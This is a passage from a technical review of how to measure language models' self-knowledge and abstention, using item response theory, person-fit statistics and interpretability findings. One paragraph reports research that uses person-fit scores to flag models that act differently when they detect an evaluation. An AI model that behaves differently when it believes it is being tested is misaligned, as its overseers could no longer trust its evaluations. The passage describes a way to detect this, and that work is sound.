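*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for the difficulty of individual questions and tasks. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine benchmarks, covering reasoning, coding, questions about images, and tasks with many steps. It did not train any of the models to abstain. Each model completed a task, reflected on its solution and stated its confidence.

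The researchers measured a task's difficulty by the share of the other three models that solved it. They then calculated AUROC using only pairs of tasks with the same share. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.765 over all pairs and 0.736 over the matched pairs. Judging by these figures, very little of the models' ability to recognise their mistakes came from shared difficulty.

The fall was larger in competition mathematics, from 0.845 to 0.746. There was no fall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam (0.815 and 0.817). This fits the results of Ashuach and colleagues, who used probes and found signs of self-knowledge on factual questions but not in mathematics.

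But the models stated their confidence after answering. A model that has just written a proof can check it for a faulty step, and so can another model given the same proof. When Xiao and colleagues let Qwen see Llama's answers, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did. The 0.736 could therefore come mostly from checking answers, which does not require privileged access and is not possible for a model that abstains before it starts work.

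Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also built XCONF, a method that records a model's past tasks, its stated confidence on each, and whether it succeeded. For a new task, XCONF finds similar past tasks on which the model was about equally confident and calculates how often the model was right. It then shows the model this record, asks for a revised confidence, and averages the two figures. With difficulty held constant, XCONF scored 0.788, about five points above stated confidence alone.

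Much of that gain probably comes from a learned profile, since the method looks up how this model did on similar tasks. When the researchers gave a model another model's record of the same tasks, AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. They conclude that models have information in common about which problems are hard, but not about their individual patterns of failure. But an outside observer with the model's record could make the same calculation. Controlling for shared difficulty doesn't remove a model's profile, so a score above 0.5 in this test can't establish item-level self-knowledge.

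### How a noisy control creates false self-knowledge

Three peers also give only a rough measure of difficulty. Suppose a set contains 10,000 easy questions, which every model solves 90% of the time, and 10,000 hard ones, which every model solves 10% of the time. Suppose also that the models' results are independent once a question's difficulty is fixed. A classifier that can only tell easy questions from hard ones has no self-knowledge, so its AUROC should be 0.5 when difficulty is properly held constant.

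The questions that exactly two of three peers solved include 2,430 easy ones and 270 hard ones. The target's results on them are as follows.

| | Target right | Target wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 2,187 | 243 |
| Hard questions | 27 | 243 |

These questions all have the same peer score, but 99% of the ones the target gets right are easy, compared with half of the ones it gets wrong. The classifier therefore scores 0.74 within this group. By symmetry, it also scores 0.74 on the questions that one peer solved.

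The problem is much smaller where all three peers agree. Of the 7,300 questions that all three solved, only 10 are hard, and the classifier scores about 0.51 on this group. The groups where all three agree contain over four-fifths of the pairs, so pooling all pairs with equal peer scores gives about 0.55. Under the method that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used, this classifier would appear to have a little knowledge beyond difficulty, when it has none.

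The error can be much larger when difficulty varies more gradually. If the set also contains 10,000 questions that every model solves half the time, a classifier that recognises all three levels scores 0.86 over all pairs and 0.71 over pairs with equal peer scores. Stated confidence scores 0.736, which is not far above 0.71.

The size of the fall is more informative. In this example, holding the peer score constant removes 40% of the difficulty classifier's lead over guessing (from 0.36 to 0.21). For the stated confidence of real models, it removed only 11% (from 0.265 to 0.236). If stated confidence reflected only shared difficulty, its lead should have fallen further, unless the three peers' results poorly predicted what the fourth model found hard. The evidence that stated confidence reflects something beyond shared difficulty is reasonably good, but this could still be answer checking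 or a learned profile.

This problem is familiar in other fields. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. Their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings were too noisy to remove the full effect of heat. The false link remained statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

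In the abstention test, difficulty has the role of temperature because it makes the target both fail and abstain. Controlling for a noisy estimate of difficulty therefore leaves a false link between failing and abstaining. Adding questions makes it more likely that this link will be mistaken for a real one, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni found that this error is usually most common when the control's reliability, the share of its variation that is not noise, is between 0.3 and 0.7. On one of Bao and colleagues' two sets of problems, the rankings from two groups of four models had a correlation of 0.52, which puts their reliability in that range.

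Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that account for measurement error. For abstention, a simple additional check is to replace the target's correctness in the regression with the correctness of a similarly able model outside the panel. If noise in the difficulty estimates is producing β₂, the other model's correctness should predict the target's abstentions about as well as the target's own correctness does. In the example with easy and hard questions, the two would predict them equally well. Kim and Moon made a similar check by replacing each model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about themselves, and the correlation fell from 0.12 to −0.01.

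### How many models, and which ones

Adding peers reduces the noise. With 11 independent peers instead of three, the classifier in the first example would score almost exactly 0.5 among pairs with equal peer scores, because a close split among the peers would be very rare.

Bao and colleagues' results give an idea of how many models a real panel needs. If two groups of four models produce rankings with a correlation of r, a standard formula for combining test scores estimates the reliability of a panel m times as large as one group:

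reliability = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With r = 0.52, all eight models together would have a reliability of 0.68, and reaching 0.9 would take about 33 models. On the other set of problems, where r was 0.85, seven would be enough. These figures are optimistic because they assume that each new model adds as much independent information as each of the first eight.

Adding a related model to the panel improves the difficulty estimates less than adding an unrelated one. Takayama and Shimizu analysed results for 6,544 model entries, but many of these were variants of a few base models. In one subject, models derived from Mistral had different average scores from other models of the same estimated ability. If related models share weaknesses that other models don't have, a large panel can produce a precise estimate of what is hard for one family rather than for models in general. Suppose that,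 after accounting for ability and difficulty, the results of any two models on a question still have a correlation of 0.05. The average of 100 models is then only as precise as the average of 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 17, independent ones.

The choice of panel models also determines what counts as shared difficulty. Models closely related to the target may lack the same facts for the same reasons. The regression would then treat those gaps as difficulty and underestimate the target's self-knowledge. A panel of much weaker models can cause the regression to overestimate it. If they all fail a question, their answers don't show whether it is slightly or far too hard for them, and a strong target may find some of these questions easy.

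Similarly, results from a panel of strong models can't be used to rank the difficulty of questions that every member solves. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated if the three best reference models all answer it correctly, and estimates ability only from the other questions. It also keeps each question's difficulty fixed when new models are added. An abstention study could fix difficulties too, so that adding a new target model would not change the difficulty scale.

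Guessing affects both sides of the regression. On a question with four options, even a very weak model has about a 25% chance, but the two-parameter model predicts a chance that falls towards zero. A three-parameter model adds a floor, g:

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With a floor of 25%, the weaker model's chance on the ordinary hard question in the first table rises from 27% to 45%.

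Lucky guesses also make self-knowledge look weaker than it is. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40, getting about 10 of them right. If it abstains on exactly the 40 it doesn't know, the regression will count those 10 abstentions as errors of self-knowledge. Forcing the model to answer each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, gives a better measure of what it knows. Kumaran and colleagues' difficulty score for GPT-4o averages 20 such runs, so it would be useful here.

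### Using the panel's answer probabilities

Researchers can get more information from each model in the panel by recording the probability it gave to the correct option, rather than only whether it chose that option. A model that gave the correct option 45% and another that gave it 2% may both get the question wrong, but the first was much closer to getting it right.

Takayama and Shimizu's method, fractional-response IRT, uses these probabilities in the same two-parameter model. For each answer, the fitting program tries to minimise

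−[q × ln P + (1 − q) × ln(1 − P)],

where P is the success rate that IRT predicts. If only a mark is available, q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's probabilities are available, q is the probability it gave to the correct option. A panel can therefore include models whose developers do not release probabilities.

In simulations, the error in the estimated difficulties and discriminations shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that supplied only right-or-wrong marks, and found that adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error slightly more than adding another 100 with marks. But when the panel already had probabilities, adding models with marks made the estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier marks the same weight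 as the probabilities.

The simulations assumed that probabilities are less noisy than marks, and that a model's average probability for the correct option equals its chance of getting the question right. The second assumption doesn't always hold for real models. For 22 models with both probabilities and marks on MMLU, the average probability of the correct option was systematically lower than accuracy. Much of the gap disappeared when the researchers converted the probabilities into marks by taking each model's most likely option. The method also doesn't suit models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final answer then depends on that reasoning.

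For abstention research, the main benefit is a better measure of what makes models uncertain. The confidence that predicted GPT-4o's abstentions may partly have reflected uncertainty that other models share, which a panel's answer probabilities could measure directly. If GPT-4o's confidence still predicted its abstentions after those probabilities were added to the regression, shared uncertainty would be a much less likely explanation of this link. Asking the same few models more often would not achieve this, because repeated answers make each model's record more precise without adding new models.

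### Comparing a question with itself

Researchers can avoid estimating difficulty altogether if they compare the same question under two conditions. In the one-parameter model, the log-odds of success are θ − b. If a model's ability is θ₁ in one condition and θ₂ in the other, the difference is

(θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂.

Difficulty cancels when we subtract the log-odds of a correct answer at two ability levels on the same question. Suppose a model's ability rises from 0 to 1. Its chance of answering correctly rises from 50% to 73% on a question with difficulty 0, and from 5% to 12% on one with difficulty 3. The changes in percentage points are very different, but the log-odds rise by 1 in both cases. In the two-parameter model, the difference in log-odds is a(θ₁ − θ₂), which depends on the question's discrimination a but still not on its difficulty.

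Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, used this method to study language rather than abstention. They gave roughly 80 models questions about local culture in 13 languages, and the same questions in English. To measure how much better the models were at English in general, they also tested them in both languages on questions that needed no local knowledge. After they subtracted that difference, the models did better in the local language in 98% of the model-language pairs examined, including many where the English score was higher before the subtraction.

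The cancellation works only if translating a question doesn't change its difficulty. A clumsy translation could change it, so the researchers had native speakers check each one. In an abstention study, adding a hint to the prompt would cause the same problem, because the hint makes the question easier for every model. An observer who reads the hint can predict that the target will abstain less.

Changing the target model's internals avoids the problem of shared difficulty, because the question stays the same. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma, they compared its confidence on each question with its unsteered confidence on the same question. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore cannot explain why steering changed how often Gemma abstained. The steering may still have changed only Gemma's willingness to answer.

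A test of self-knowledge should vary whether the target knows the answer. Researchers could teach one copy of a model a set of obscure facts, leave them out of another copy's training, and compare how often the two abstain on the same questions. Shared difficulty would be identical for both copies. To rule out a learned profile, the researchers would also need to choose the facts at random within each topic, so that the first copy could not just learn that it now does well on that topic. A later section develops this comparison into a full experiment.

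## Person-fit analysis and a model's unexpected hits and misses

Item response theory (IRT) predicts how likely a model of a given ability is to answer each question correctly, but some results are unexpected. A strong model may miss a question that nearly every other model gets right, or a weak model may correctly answer one that the others miss. If abstention training has taught a model only which questions are hard, it will answer the easy question it would get wrong and decline the hard one it would get right. A model with item-level self-knowledge should decline the easy question and answer the hard one.

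Educational testers look for surprises like these to catch cheating and careless answering. They use person-fit analysis, which measures how well a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers matches what IRT predicts for someone of that ability. A poor match on a mathematics test may come from guessing, cheating or an unusual approach to the questions, according to *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*.

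### Measuring how unusual a pattern is

Suppose IRT gives a model chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of answering four questions correctly. The chances add up to 2, so we would expect about two correct answers. A total of exactly two looks normal, but the pattern may still be odd if the model got the two hardest questions right.

The simplest measure counts Guttman errors, which *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* defines as pairs of questions in which the test-taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one. On a four-question test, a model that gets only the two easiest questions right makes no Guttman errors, and one that gets only the two hardest right makes four.

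This count treats a pair of nearly equal questions like a pair that are far apart. Two other statistics, infit and outfit, use the predicted chances P. If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there are L questions, then

outfit = (1/L) × Σ (x − P)² / [P(1 − P)]

infit = Σ (x − P)² / Σ P(1 − P).

Infit and outfit should both be around 1 for a model that behaves as IRT predicts. Outfit is more sensitive to unexpected answers on very easy or very hard questions, and infit to unexpected answers on questions close to the test-taker's level. *Child development with the D-score* applies them to young children's developmental milestones and gives 3 as the customary limit, above which researchers discard a child's record as implausible.

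The most widely used statistic is l_z, which measures how probable the whole pattern is, compared with the patterns IRT would usually produce. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a form equivalent to

l_z = Σ (x − P) × w / √[Σ P(1 − P) × w²], where w = ln[P / (1 − P)].

The weight w is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 2.20 for a chance of 0.9, 0.85 for 0.7, and the same numbers with a minus sign for 0.1 and 0.3. For the pattern right, right, wrong, wrong, the top of the fraction is

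0.1 × 2.20 + 0.3 × 0.85 + (−0.3) × (−0.85) + (−0.1) × (−2.20) ≈ 0.95.

The denominator is about 1.08, so l_z is about 0.88. For the reverse pattern, the numerator is −5.14, so l_z is about −4.75. Large negative values indicate misfit.

| Answers, easiest question first | Guttman errors | Infit | Outfit | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, wrong | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Right, wrong, right, wrong | 1 | 1.67 | 1.22 | −0.69 |
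| Right, wrong, wrong, right | 2 | 2.33 | 2.97 | −1.94 |
| Wrong, wrong, right, right | 4 | 4.33 | 5.67 | −4.75 |

Four questions illustrate the formula but are far too few for a real test. Analysts judge l_z against a standard bell curve, where a value of −4.75 or lower occurs about once in a million times. But the true chance of the last pattern is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0009, or about one in 1,100. An analyst who flagged every value below −1.645, expecting 5% false alarms, would flag 10% of models that follow IRT perfectly.

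### Correcting for estimated ability

The formula also assumes that we know the model's ability. In practice, analysts usually estimate it from the same answers they are checking, and the estimate shifts to suit those answers. As a result, l_z varies less than the bell curve assumes, and the test misses some real misfits. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, which Sinharay puts in a simpler form. Under the square root, the analyst replaces Σ P(1 − P)w² with

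Σ P(1 − P)w² − Var(θ̂) × (Σ P′w)².

Here Var(θ̂) is the variance of the ability estimate, and P′ is how fast the chance of success rises with ability. The smaller variance moves l_z further from zero.

In the four-question example, the correction is zero if the questions discriminate equally well, because the easy and hard questions balance. If the chances were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 instead, the correction would reduce the variance from 0.93 to 0.24 and nearly double l_z. The correction therefore matters most for models that get most of the questions right, as strong models do on many benchmarks. If the ability estimate comes from a separate set of questions, its error is independent of the answers being checked, so the analyst should add the second term rather than subtract it.

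Sinharay simulated test-takers whose answers followed IRT perfectly, so every flag was a false alarm. With 12 questions and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the corrected statistic flagged 1.2% of them. A version in common software, which includes an unnecessary extra term, flagged 1.6%. A dozen questions can be enough to control false alarms, but these figures don't measure how many real misfits such a short test would catch.

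### Person-fit on language models

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave medical exam questions to 71 language models and fitted a separate two-parameter IRT model to each of 11 topics. IRT predicted 83.3% of held-out answers correctly, so about one in six went against prediction. They then calculated Zh (another name for l_z) for each language model on each topic and flagged values below −1.96.

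Weak models were flagged as misfits more often than average or strong ones, though misfits appeared at every level of ability. Most of the flagged weak models had correctly answered three or more very hard questions, which fewer than a fifth of the models had solved. Luo and colleagues attribute this to "format brittleness", meaning that the models respond to the surface form of a question.

Guessing is a simpler explanation, because the two-parameter model doesn't account for it. A language model that guesses on 12 four-option questions will get about three right. Weak language models would then misfit more often even if they had no unusual knowledge.

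Misses on easy questions can mislead too. OpenAI's codex-mini, which ranked third, got 88.5% of the easiest group of questions right, but 98.1% of the next easiest group. The researchers required a one-letter reply and counted any other format as a failure, so some of the misses may be formatting errors rather than medical mistakes. An abstention study would have to count badly formatted replies separately from wrong answers.

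In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used l_z on safety tests, counting a safe response as a correct answer, to find models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Such a model may fail easy items and pass hard ones despite an ordinary total score, and l_z can flag this improbable pattern.

### Does the model abstain on its surprises?

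Neither study tested models trained to abstain. Person-fit analysis of answers alone could not settle what such training teaches, because it measures how unusual a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is, and a model can have an unusual pattern without being able to predict it.

A model with a normal l_z can still have unexpected hits and misses. If its chance of success on each of a set of questions is 0.9, IRT predicts that it will miss one in ten, and a model that does so fits well. A model with self-knowledge could still recognise which ones it was going to miss. For abstention, it therefore matters whether the model's abstentions track its unexpected hits and misses on individual questions.

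For each question, researchers can calculate two differences:

surprise in correctness = x − P

surprise in abstention = y − A.

Here x is 1 if the forced answer is right, and y is 1 if the model abstains when allowed to. P is the chance of success predicted by IRT, and A is this model's chance of abstaining, predicted from the question's difficulty. Researchers can estimate A by fitting a smooth curve to the model's abstentions against P. They then correlate x's deviation from P with y's deviation from A across questions. The correlation will be negative if the model abstains more than expected on questions it unexpectedly misses and less than expected on those it unexpectedly gets right.

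In an invented example, two models give the same forced answers to 100 easy questions (P = 0.9) and 100 hard ones (P = 0.1). Each abstains on 20 easy and 80 hard questions. One model abstains based on difficulty alone, and the other has some self-knowledge.

| Questions | Abstentions, difficulty only | Abstentions, some self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 90 easy, would be right | 18 | 12 |
| 10 easy, would be wrong | 2 | 8 |
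| 10 hard, would be right | 8 | 2 |
| 90 hard, would be wrong | 72 | 78 |

The two models have the same l_z because l_z depends only on their answers. The raw correlation between being right and abstaining is −0.48 for the difficulty-only model and −0.72 for the other, so by this measure both seem to have some self-knowledge. The correlation of surprises is zero for the difficulty-only model and −0.5 for the other.

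| What the model relies on | Hard questions it would get right | Easy questions it would get wrong | Correlation of surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | Usually abstains | Usually answers | About zero |
| A learned profile | Answers more on its strong topics | Abstains more on its weak topics | Negative, but about zero within a topic |
| Item-level self-knowledge | Usually answers | Usually abstains | Negative, even within a topic |

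A threshold shift would change how often the model abstains on both kinds of question, but would leave a correlation of zero at zero.

This correlation tests much the same thing as the coefficient β₂ in the regression described earlier, and it needs the same check against noisy difficulty estimates. Unlike β₂, it lets researchers examine unexpected hits and unexpected misses separately. Having an obscure fact might make a model less likely to abstain, while lacking a common one might not make it more likely to, and a single coefficient would hide the difference.

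### The nearest published tests

No published study appears to have correlated these two surprises in a model trained to abstain. In the closest test of individual questions, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) prompted 20 leading models to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question. The questions came from six benchmarks, including ones on factual recall, law, mathematics and scientific coding.

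Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. For each question, they subtracted one model's confidence from the other's, did the same with their results, and then measured how well the two differences agreed. Because both models answer the same question, this removes much of the effect of its difficulty. If a model's confidence reflects its own strengths, the more confident model should tend to do better.

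The agreement was small, and adjusting for differences in the models' overall rates eliminated it. This adjustment matters because a stronger model may also answer yes more readily. On questions of medium difficulty, it will then be both more confident and more often right than its partner, even if neither model has any self-knowledge. On the factual questions, most of the variation in confidence came from a single difficulty scale that the models shared, and the models differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

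Mathematics seemed to be an exception only when one model in the pair had training in step-by-step reasoning and the other did not. The reasoning models had tried to solve each problem before saying whether they could.

This is the best evidence so far that prompted models judge individual questions by shared difficulty. But a single yes or no is a crude measure of confidence, and noise in both confidence and results makes self-knowledge harder to detect. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier given the model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's yes or no did. The yes-or-no answers therefore left out some of the information in the reasoning, which abstention training might teach a model to use.

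Kim and Moon correlated surprises over kinds of visual question rather than individual questions. When they fine-tuned the open model GLM-4.6V-Flash to predict its own accuracy, the correlation between its surprising predictions and its surprising results on new kinds of question rose from about zero to 0.36. But it rose to 0.40 when they trained the same model to predict the accuracy of another model, which tended to be strong where GLM was weak, so the rise did not depend on training with GLM's own results. For the other two models they trained, the correlation stayed low or fell, which suggests that a few dozen kinds of question give a noisy estimate. An abstention study would need the same control, with one copy of the model trained on its own labels and another on a different model's.

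### Luck

Many unexpected hits and misses are accidents. Bao and colleagues give two examples from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice competition mathematics. One problem stated that √(x + 2) = 2 and asked for (x + 2)². All seven other models in the study solved it, but Qwen chose the wrong option. When the researchers reworded the problem in seven ways, Qwen got it right every time. The other problem was an equation in complex numbers that six of the other seven models got wrong. Qwen got the original right, but across seven rewordings it chose the correct option twice and a wrong option three times, and gave no valid answer twice.

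A test based on single attempts would record that Qwen cannot solve the first problem and can solve the second. A model with perfect self-knowledge might answer the first and decline the second, and the test would count both decisions as mistakes. Luck therefore pushes the correlation of surprises towards zero and hides self-knowledge.

The remedy is to force the model to answer each question many times, with new wordings and reordered options, and to replace x with the share of correct answers. Repeating the same prompt isn't enough if the model always gives its most probable answer, because the answer won't change.

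Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 1,000 hard four-option questions and guesses on the other 950. In a single attempt it will get about 288 right, 238 of them by luck. If researchers count only the questions it gets right five times out of five, about 51 remain, only one of them by luck. This assumes that the guesses are independent. A real model may keep choosing the right option for a poor reason, such as the other options looking odd, and repeating the question would not reveal that.

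Repeated answers to the same question also show how consistent a model is, which is different from how accurate it is. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) separates the two in models trained to predict their own accuracy by comparing how strongly their stated confidence correlates with each. The same comparison would also work for abstention. A model that abstains only when its answers vary would decline questions it gets right only by luck, but it would still answer those it consistently gets wrong.

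### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, models that give the right answer will be marked wrong, and IRT will rate the question as hard. A model that is confident in the right answer then seems to be choosing to answer a hard question and getting it wrong. A model with no knowledge of the subject may pick the answer in the key, which looks like an unexpected hit, and may sensibly abstain when allowed to. Both cases make self-knowledge look weaker than it is.

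Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use IRT to find these errors. They start from a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling d to the three-parameter model's floor for guessing:

P = g + (d − g) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the answer key. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key than weaker ones, which suggests that the key is wrong.

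The audit covered about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. GPT-5.4 judged the 200 most suspicious questions by combining several strong models' opinions of the disputed answers, and it found that 95% had a wrong answer key. An error that all strong models share could therefore escape both the audit and this check. Some of the mistakes came from older datasets that benchmark builders had copied without correction. Other flagged questions had no single best answer, and an abstention study should drop those as well.

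One reward model, which scores other models' answers for use in training, matched the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. A model that often matches wrong keys has probably learned from them. Land and Bikel suggest that the benchmark's questions may have leaked into the model's training data, or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

### Leaked questions

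A question that leaked into every model's training data will look easy and cause few surprises, but one that leaked to only one model can cause an unexpected hit. That model will probably answer rather than abstain, which makes the correlation of surprises more negative, as self-knowledge would. The model does have the answer, so its confidence is somewhat justified. But it may be responding to familiar wording, and might abstain if the question were reworded.

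Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, look for leaked test questions by comparing a model's accuracy on original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. After correcting for the difficulty of the paraphrases, they found that these models did 19 percentage points better on the original wording, while models fine-tuned only on legitimate training questions did one point worse.

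The correction is essential because paraphrasing can make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording for this reason. The method also fails if the paraphrases themselves have leaked. Models trained on them did nine points worse on the originals, and the leak was detectable only by comparison with newly written questions.

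Xiao and Cheng found that leaks had mostly raised the scores of 47 public models by similar amounts. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unequal advantage that both paraphrases and new questions confirmed. This suggests that leaks do not distort leaderboard comparisons much, but they could still distort a study of individual surprises. The smallest average advantage the method can detect on a benchmark is about 3.4 to 5 percentage points, so it would probably not detect that a model had memorised 2% of the questions. In the example with 1,000 hard questions, that would be 20 of the 50 answers the model knows. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing new questions about the same facts and counting a hit only if the model gets those right too.

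## What abstention training changes inside the model

Item response theory and person-fit analysis use only a model's answers and abstentions. They can show that a trained model abstains more often on questions it would get wrong, but not how it does so. To find out what the training changed inside the model, researchers also have to examine its activations and weights.

Abstention training might build a new classifier that learns from the examples which kinds of question to decline. Or the model might already compute a signal that correlates with being wrong, and training might only connect that signal to the words "I don't know". Connecting an existing signal should take fewer examples than building a new classifier.

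A signal that exists in the model before abstention training may track something other than self-knowledge. For example, the model could already compute how famous a person is, and training could connect obscurity to abstention. The model would then decline questions about obscure people whether or not it had learned the answers.

### Features for known and unknown names

Early evidence for an existing signal came from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?* They studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

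x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed direction in the activations, called a feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any text, most of the a's are zero, and many features correspond to something a person can recognise.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the base model, which had not yet had chat training, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They looked for features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, where Ashuach and colleagues' self-probes also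 began to show an advantage on factual questions.

The researchers then tested these features in the chat version of the model, which Google had trained partly on examples that encourage it to decline rather than hallucinate. When they added the unknown-name feature to the activations of the 2-billion-parameter model, it declined almost every question. Adding the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often and led it to invent facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. When they changed the weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction, the model declined far less often. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

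Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism, because the features came from the base model. The strongest evidence for this is the result from changing the weights, which shows that much of the chat model's declining to answer depended on a direction that existed before chat training. But a dictionary made from the base model's activations won't contain a feature that chat training created, so the search could have missed a new classifier working alongside the old one.

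It is also unclear how the feature causes the model to decline. Adding it made later parts of the network attend less to the name, including the parts that retrieve facts about it. The feature may trigger the "I don't know" directly, or it may block recall, with some other mechanism then producing that response because the fact is missing.

### Declining by default

Researchers have traced some steps of a related circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find…". These "can't answer" features are active by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation between a person and an assistant. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, which allows the model to answer.

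When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, it named a seemingly random sport. The account is incomplete, because activating the features for unknown names didn't make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

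The same model continued with "pickleball" when given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the conversation format. This suggests that fine-tuning made the assistant decline by default unless a name is familiar. If so, training connected an existing familiarity signal to a new default. But the circuit comes from the finished model, so we can't tell how much of it existed before fine-tuning.

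### Does the signal track memory or fame?

The features in Ferrando and colleagues' study may track fame rather than the model's own memory. The study sorted names into two groups by what the model could recall about them, but different models mostly recall facts about the same famous names. A feature that tracked fame would have separated the two groups almost as well.

The researchers also tested the models on the titles of 283 songs released after their training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name features were more active on these titles and the known-name features were less active. But other models of the same age wouldn't have known the songs either, so the features could be responding to what a particular model remembers or to how obscure a name is in general. A better test would use names that one model knows and another of similar ability doesn't.

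A model can also recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. The model had apparently learned to recognise Karpathy's name but not which papers he wrote. Even if these features reflect the model's own memory of a person, they are too coarse to provide self-knowledge about individual questions.

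Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that is closer to what item-level self-knowledge would require. They recorded the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2B at the end of each question, before the model answered, and looked for features that differed between questions it then got right and questions it got wrong. This feature separated the two groups best, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "reasons unknown". They did not control for how hard the questions were for other models, so this feature too could reflect shared difficulty.

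### Wrong answers that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. For example, many models associate Barack Obama with Chicago. That association produces a right answer about where he worked but a wrong one about where he was born.

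The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for 12,293 facts. To test whether an answer relied on what the model had learned about the subject, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the probabilities changed more than the average for correct answers. They called the other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations, such as a guess at the birthplace of someone the model has learned nothing about.

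This division is closely related to the subject's fame. For subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's replies were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For those with the most views, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so nearly three in ten hallucinations about famous subjects came from real associations.

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA to decline, using 1,000 unassociated hallucinations with each answer replaced by a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations before fine-tuning, 28% of those that had produced associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

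The table shows how well several measures separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The last row is estimated from how often the model declines, assuming that its readiness to decline follows bell curves of equal width.

| Measure, for LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, unassociated hallucinations | AUROC, associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
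| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Declining after training (estimated) | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The trained model's decisions to decline were about as informative as page-view counts, which anyone can look up. This is some of the most direct evidence that abstention training can teach a model to decline based on something close to fame. It doesn't prove that the model used fame, because relying on the strength of its own association with a name would produce much the same pattern. Page views are also a crude measure of how often a name appeared in the training text, so a better measure of fame might score above 0.87.

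The probe's score of 0.69 on associated hallucinations shows that the activations contain some information about correctness beyond how famous the subject is. Part of that information may come from the kind of fact requested, since a model may usually be right about where politicians worked and wrong about where they were born.

A copy of LLaMA trained on 1,000 examples to decline associated hallucinations declined only 33% of new ones. If fine-tuning could easily build a detector for any kind of mistake, the model should have declined more of them. The low rate suggests that training depends heavily on distinctions the model already makes.

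### Several kinds of uncertainty

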